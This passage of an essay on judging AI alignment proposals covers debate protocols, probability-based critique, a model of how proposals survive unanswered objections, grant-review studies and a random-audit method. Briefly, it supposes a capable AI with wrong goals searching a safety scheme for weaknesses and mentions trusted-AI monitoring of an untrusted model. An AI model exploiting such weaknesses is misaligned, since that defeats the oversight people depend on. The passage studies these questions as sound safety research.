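The sensitivity Bob calculates is the same quantity as ρ in prover–estimator debate. If Alice's answer is false, each round has at least a 1 in ρ chance of leading to another false subclaim. If ρ is at most 4 and a debate has five rounds, Bob has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching her in each debate, so about 3,000 debates give him a 95 percent chance of catching her at least once. Checking everything would take far more work. If every claim splits into 99 subclaims, five rounds of splitting produce about 9.5 billion of them.

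Li and colleagues proved that this works for each individual question, rather than on average. Honest play is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in the 2025 protocol the estimator's best strategy could depend on the prover's. An honest Alice still has to find a split with low sensitivity and know the answers to the resulting subclaims.

They also proved that no protocol can do much better on the same argument if its only access to human judgment is through asking questions. Bob can have the 1,000-step argument thrown out as too sensitive, or accept a limit of 1,000 and find the fault once in 1,000 debates. Doing much better would require a more robust argument from Alice for the same conclusion, or knowledge of human judgment beyond the answers people give.

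Removing Bob doesn't avoid the problem either. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) has a single AI system prove its answer to the judge. The method works if the conclusion would survive errors in a small share of the human judgments, or if those judgments follow a particular kind of algebraic pattern. The first condition is another form of robustness, and there is little reason to expect human judgments to meet the second.

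### What human debaters can borrow

A critic who suspects a flaw but can't find it can still put probabilities on the disputed steps. Suppose a critic is 90 percent sure that the hypothetical training scheme fails, but gives each of the three claims it depends on only a 10 percent chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false can't be more than 30 percent, whether or not the doubts are related. To be consistent, the critic has to raise at least one of the three figures, lower the 90 percent, or name a fourth claim that the scheme depends on. Any of these would help the proposer, and estimating the probabilities takes a few minutes.

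The proposer can then answer only the claim on which the critic seems most mistaken. A critic with a vague but justified suspicion doesn't have to guess where the problem is, as they would if asked for a single point. The proposer may be tempted to choose the easiest claim, so the critic should restate all three figures after the answer. This shows onlookers how much of the objection remains, including any unchanged doubt about the other two claims.

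Onlookers can misjudge who won a debate if they rely on such figures. Barnes and Christiano describe a claim that has a 98 percent chance of being true. In 98 cases out of 100, a debater who says 99.99 percent will look more accurate than one who says 98 percent, even though 98 percent is correct. To deal with this, they used a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities on average. Forum users rarely settle enough questions for such a rule to work, so the figures are more useful for deciding what to discuss than for judging who won.

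Critics can also ask a version of Bob's question about sensitivity: how many steps could be wrong before the conclusion fails? A plan that needs 20 independent steps, each 95 percent likely to succeed, has only about a 36 percent chance of working. The proposer then has to make the steps more certain or find separate support for the conclusion. It would be unfair to demand that a mathematical proof survive wrong steps, since a proof normally needs every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and keep prover–estimator debate for less exact ones.

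The guarantees don't apply to human debates, because they depend on playing the game many times, so that an average gain of 0.001 can eventually influence training. A proposer usually has only one debate about a scheme, and nobody would notice a gain that small.

In prover–estimator debate, Bob also has to be about as capable as Alice. A newcomer who gives a specialist's claim a 50 percent chance of being true may do so only because they don't understand it. A specialist can exploit this by splitting a weak argument into technical steps that the newcomer has no basis for doubting. In the October 2026 protocol, Bob needs less knowledge but still has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion.

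Both protocols assume that the debaters agree on how the truth of the subclaims determines the truth of the conclusion, but people arguing about alignment often disagree about this. The proposer and critic might agree that the filter blocks 95 percent of badly explained actions but disagree about whether this makes the system safe. A forum also doesn't take points from a critic whose doubts prove wrong, so a critic there can assign a 50 percent doubt to every step without penalty.

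## Judging a proposal when objections went unanswered

A funder comparing two alignment proposals will usually find that both have unanswered objections. Preferring the proposal whose author has answered every critic favors sound proposals to some extent, because a true objection is hard to answer. It also favors authors who made few claims and had plenty of time to defend them.

### A model of surviving criticism

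Suppose a proposal makes *k* claims, each claim draws one objection, and the author answers each objection independently with probability *q*. If the proposal stays in good standing only if the author answers every objection, the probability that it does so is *q*^*k*.

If each claim draws one objection, authors answer 90 percent of objections, and a funder rejects any proposal with an unanswered objection, then a vague proposal with two claims survives 81 percent of the time. An equally good but specific proposal with ten claims survives 35 percent of the time. A funder who starts with 100 proposals of each kind therefore gets a shortlist that is 70 percent vague. A second round of fresh objections would raise that to 84 percent.

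A larger team can avoid most of this penalty. If colleagues catch four in five of the objections a lone author would miss, *q* rises from 0.9 to 0.98, and the specific proposal survives 82 percent of the time.

| Share of objections answered | 2 claims | 5 claims | 10 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 98% | 96% | 90% | 82% |

The most doubtful assumption is that one missed objection ruins a proposal. If readers forgive one miss, the lone author's specific proposal survives 74 percent of the time instead of 35 percent, and if they forgive two, it survives 93 percent of the time. Misses also tend to cluster, because an author who is too busy to answer one objection is probably too busy to answer the rest. If nine authors in ten answer every objection and the tenth answers none, each objection still has a 90 percent chance of an answer, but 90 percent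 of proposals survive, however many claims they make.

The number of objections also depends on who is reading. Quintin Pope reported that his earlier, more careful post on Yudkowsky's evolution argument got less than 5 percent as many comments in seven months as his podcast critique got in a day. Someone involved in running the site replied that people enjoy discussing the flaws in popular, off-the-cuff presentations, and that most comments come from heated threads. Under a rule that counts unanswered objections, the careful post would score very well, mainly because few people had commented on it.

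The model also assigns the same *q* to sound and flawed proposals, which understates how well the rule works. Authors who have thought hard about a scheme can answer more objections in the same time. If careful authors answer 95 percent of objections and careless ones 80 percent, a careful ten-claim proposal survives 60 percent of the time and a careless one 11 percent. The rule then identifies careful authors fairly well, but it does much worse if *q* mostly reflects how much free time authors have.

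### Vague proposals and small ones

Expert readers may refuse to accept a vague argument because it gives critics little to refute. This happened to Nate Soares in 2022, when he criticized about a dozen research plans in one post. He argued that most of them ignored what he called the sharp left turn, the point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behavior does not. He wrote most of the post as imaginary conversations with the researchers. He showed a few of these to the people concerned, but that delayed the post, so he didn't ask most of the others for corrections.

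People behind at least five of the plans replied, and several began by correcting Soares's description. Soares had treated having an AI ask humans about ambiguous cases as central to Stuart Armstrong's method, but Armstrong said it was a minor part that he had repeatedly tried to play down. Owen Cotton-Barratt said his work on truthful AI had not been an attempt at the hard part of alignment. He accepted that Soares could blame him for choosing other work, but not for missing the point.

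Paul Christiano answered at length. He wanted to know what the AI would be computing after the sharp left turn and why particular methods would then fail. He found Soares's account too vague to test and suspected that the vagueness hid fatal holes in the argument. Soares had therefore avoided a counterexample but failed to convince an expert.

Soares and Yudkowsky have also praised people for being specific. They disagreed with OpenAI's alignment research plan, which was to use relatively unaligned AI to help align AI. But Rob Bensinger, their colleague at MIRI, wrote a post on their behalf that strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish the plan and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. These cases suggest that experts often notice and dislike vagueness, but a less expert funder may notice only that nobody has refuted the vague proposal.

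Small proposals, which require readers to accept little that is new, should also do well under the rule. The best evidence comes from medical research grants. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) had 142 researchers at an American medical school score 150 short proposals on endocrine disease from 1 to 10. Each scored 15, chosen at random, without knowing who had written them. A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and Boudreau and colleagues measured its novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical papers.

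Boudreau and colleagues estimated that moving from the least novel proposal to the most novel lowered the score by 2.67 points, about one standard deviation. But this penalty came mostly from the most novel fifth of proposals, and among the least novel, a little more novelty raised the score. Reviewers seem to have disliked very unusual ideas rather than preferred the least novel ones. Nobody can assign novelty to proposals at random, and the researchers couldn't rule out that very novel research really is worse on average.

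The researchers could assign reviewers at random, so their finding about expertise is firmer. Reviewers whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose research was furthest away, probably because specialists notice more faults. Their criticism is worth having, but it makes comparisons unfair if specialists have examined only one of two proposals. An alignment proposal with twelve objections from specialists may be better than one with two objections from people who skimmed it.

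### How criticism spreads among reviewers

Once one reader has criticized a proposal, others may look harder for faults. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues tested this in *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (2021), using two real grant competitions with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. One competition gave small prizes for ideas about using computation in medicine, and the other gave five awards of up to $50,000 for research on microbes in the human body. Reviewers scored a proposal, saw a range of scores that the researchers had invented but attributed to other reviewers, and could then revise their own.

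Reviewers who saw scores lower than their own cut theirs by 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45, compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own. The scales ran to 8 in one competition and 9 in the other. In the second competition, reviewers also explained their decisions. Among reviewers who saw lower scores, 85 percent of explanations discussed the merits of the proposal, often a weakness. Among those who saw higher scores, 74 percent discussed the merits, and more of the other explanations expressed confidence in the reviewer's first judgment.

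The difference between 0.76 and 0.45 probably overstates the bias, because reviewers who start with a very high score can only see lower ones, and those who start very low can only see higher ones. Among reviewers who started in the middle and could have seen either, scores moved down by 0.63 and up by 0.56, or by 0.66 and 0.50 after adjusting for the first score. Both differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

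Lane and colleagues also looked at the 160 cases in which the invented scores happened to match what other reviewers really thought. Reviewers lowered their own scores in 40 of these cases and raised them in 14. Ranking the proposals by the revised scores replaced four of the ten winners in one competition and two of the five in the other. The researchers didn't measure the proposals' risk or how the projects turned out, so the experiment can't show whether the new winners were safer or better.

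If forum readers behave similarly, a prominent unanswered objection may attract more objections, increasing *k* for reasons unrelated to the number of claims. A funder can reduce this effect by asking reviewers to judge the proposal independently before they read the comments.

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that funding agencies typically rank proposals by their average score, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high scores. Requiring an answer to every objection is even harsher, because one dissenter can block a proposal that two other reviewers love, even when its average score matches that of a proposal all three find acceptable.

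Grant applicants in these experiments could not reply, so the results are about how judges reacted to novelty and criticism. They don't measure how much the effort of answering objections affects which proposals survive.

### Staff and persistence

Nobody seems to have measured how far a larger staff helps a proposal survive criticism, and both grant experiments hid the applicants' names. In alignment, the advantage is easy to see in individual cases. Bensinger helped write and edit Soares's critique, and when Soares criticized ARC's work, both Christiano and a colleague replied. A lone proposer has to do all the writing, editing and replying. But colleagues also find mistakes before publication, so a proposal from a large team may survive partly because it is better.

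Boudreau and colleagues cite research showing that a third to a half of applicants whose grant proposals are rejected give up that line of work. The US National Institutes of Health funded fewer than one application in six at the time. If every attempt has a one-in-six chance, someone who tries three times has a 42 percent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 17 percent for someone who tries once. But some who try again will have improved their proposals, and people with better ideas may be more willing to continue.

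Pope kept writing about evolution, and one of his later essays on it won a $50,000 first prize in a 2023 contest run by Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research. The contest asked for arguments that might change Open Philanthropy's views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, and it received 135 submissions. The judges rewarded an argument whose early version had drawn few comments, but they didn't necessarily accept it. A member of staff said that the winning entries had not moved the judges' views much and that other colleagues might have chosen different winners.

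The prize also prompted new criticism of the essay, in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*. Another funder who used the rule about unanswered objections could then have held that criticism against Pope, although he faced it only because he had won.

Other people never publish. A mathematics graduate student moving into alignment wrote a private list of disagreements with Yudkowsky's reasons for pessimism, and it overlapped a great deal with a list that Christiano later published. The student kept quiet mainly because turning the notes into a proper post would take a lot of effort. The second reason was a fear that readers would dismiss a newcomer and that this would hurt the student's new career. A newcomer with a proposal has the same reasons to say nothing as this critic did, and a funder who only reads public debates won't find out that the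 proposal exists.

### The case for harsh filtering

A funder could accept all of this and still want to reject any proposal with an unanswered objection. Someone attacking a computer system needs only one weakness, and a capable AI system with the wrong goals might search a safety scheme for one too. The survival model also applies here if *q* is the probability that a claim is true, rather than a measure of stamina, so a scheme that depends on more claims has more ways to fail.

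Most proposals are probably flawed. Counterexamples defeated most of the entries in ARC's contest, for example. When most proposals are bad and new ones are easy to produce, losing some good ones does little harm. One researcher argued that, for proposals written by AI, it mattered much more to avoid accepting a bad one than to recognize every good one, because more computing power could always produce more candidates.

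John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, defended harsh filtering in the discussion of Soares's post. He said that researchers who examine many strategies soon see similar bottlenecks recur, and can mostly dismiss any strategy that doesn't obviously address them, even before anyone has described the bottlenecks formally. Otherwise, he argued, they would waste a lot of time on hopeless ideas. He suggested perhaps spot-checking a dismissed strategy occasionally.

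Christiano agreed that a pattern of failures would justify this, but he hadn't seen one for the sharp left turn, because existing strategies already failed for simpler reasons. He compared the situation to a skeptic complaining to a cryptographer, who is trying to stop attackers from intercepting messages, that the real difficulty is that security is hard. He thought people who are good at security spend most of their time on concrete risks.

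The argument from security is convincing when someone is about to rely on a scheme, but it gives much less support to the preference for vague proposals. A vague proposal with two stated claims may depend on eight more that its author hasn't worked out. Anyone who builds it will have to fill those in, and the fact that critics can't see them yet doesn't make the proposal more likely to work.

How harshly to judge a proposal also depends on the decision being made. If relying on a flawed scheme would do eight times as much harm as relying on a sound one would do good, a company should be at least 89 percent sure that a scheme is sound before using it. An unanswered objection that might be fatal is then a good reason to wait. But if the company will otherwise launch the same system with weaker protection, it should compare the scheme with that weaker protection. By contrast, a research grant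 whose success would be worth five times its cost needs only a 20 percent chance of success to break even.

Soares doubted that Wentworth's research would succeed, but he praised it because success would solve a large part of the problem. He said that if a hundred largely unrelated research programs were as promising, he would start to think the odds were favorable. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 87 percent. A funder who rejected every program with an unanswered objection might fund none of them.

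### What stamina adds to truth

The harsh rule removes some proposals because the author couldn't answer an objection and others because the author didn't get around to it. To see how much each reason contributes, suppose a funder has 100 proposals with ten claims each. Twenty are sound, and each of the other eighty has one fatal flaw, which a critic points out. Authors answer 90 percent of the mistaken objections. When an objection is fatal, 10 percent of authors write a reply that is wrong but convincing.

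The funder could reject every proposal with an unanswered objection, or settle those objections and reject a proposal only if one of them is fatal.

| What the funder does | Sound proposals kept | Flawed proposals kept | Share of those kept that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Rejects any proposal with an unanswered objection | 7 | 3 | 69% |
| Settles unanswered objections and rejects for fatal ones | 20 | 8 | 71% |

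Both methods produce a much more reliable list than keeping every proposal, because both reject proposals whose authors can't answer a fatal objection. Rejecting proposals for missed answers as well removes sound and flawed ones at nearly the same rate, so the list becomes shorter but stays about as reliable. The funder also loses 13 of the 20 sound proposals. If only one of the hundred proposals were sound, this stricter rule would reject it 65 percent of the time.

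The harsh rule does save the funder a lot of work. This example has about 164 unanswered objections, and settling them all at four hours each would take about 656 hours. That is about 50 hours for each additional sound proposal, which may be worthwhile for a large funder but is too much for someone reading a forum in the evening. The result also assumes that *q* is the same for good and bad authors. If people with sound proposals answer more of the mistaken objections than others do, a missing answer is some evidence against a proposal, and the harsh rule performs better than in this example.

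Either way, some wrong replies were convincing, so about three in ten of the surviving proposals are flawed. That is far too many for a company deciding whether to rely on a proposal.

### Auditing a random sample

A funder who can't settle every objection can settle a few chosen at random. This is much less work, and the result doesn't depend on how much free time the author had.

1. Bring the proposals to the same level of detail. Suppose the invented scheme, in which a second model scores explanations, is competing with a proposal to "have a trusted AI watch the untrusted one". The funder should ask the rival proposer what the trusted AI will see, who will train it, what it will do when it becomes suspicious and how anyone will test it. Any choice that the proposer can't describe counts as an open objection. If the rival is only a rough idea, the funder should compare it with other rough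 ideas and consider a small grant to work out the details.
2. List the unanswered objections to each proposal, restated and merged as for triage. If specialists have examined only one of the proposals, ask a specialist to spend an hour or two criticizing the other.
3. Take out any objection that would be fatal if it were right. Someone other than the proposer should make this choice. If people are about to build or use the scheme, somebody has to settle all of these objections, because a sample could miss the one that matters.
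4. Number the remaining objections and let a random number generator choose which to settle. Decide on the size of the sample beforehand, and don't replace a difficult objection with an easier one. If the reviewer runs out of time, the result for that objection is "undecided".
5. Settle the chosen objections and record the reasons. The proposer should have a chance to correct misunderstandings, but shouldn't have to write a full reply.
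6. Estimate the share of unanswered objections that are sound, and how much each sound one reduces the proposal's value.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate. Suppose 12 unanswered objections to the invented scheme remain after the fatal ones are removed, and the funder settles four of them in 16 hours. The table shows how often all four would turn out mistaken.

| Sound objections among the 12 | Chance that all four checked are mistaken |
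|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 6 | 3% |

If all four objections checked are mistaken, that is therefore good evidence that fewer than half of the 12 are sound, but weak evidence that none are. If one of the four is sound, the best estimate is three out of 12, though anything from one to eight is reasonably consistent with that result. A funder who finds one sound objection in four for the invented scheme and two in four for its rival has learned very little about which is better, and should check more objections if the choice is important.

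Funders can learn more by combining their results. If several of them settled 30 randomly chosen objections from many proposals and found that six were sound, they could estimate that about 20 percent of such objections are sound, with a plausible range of roughly 10 to 37 percent. Someone judging a new proposal could start from that estimate instead of guessing how likely an unanswered objection is to be sound.

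The sample should also include a few objections that authors did answer. If a reviewer checks five replies and finds two wrong, the funder should treat the remaining replies as unsettled too, even if every comment on the proposal has a reply.
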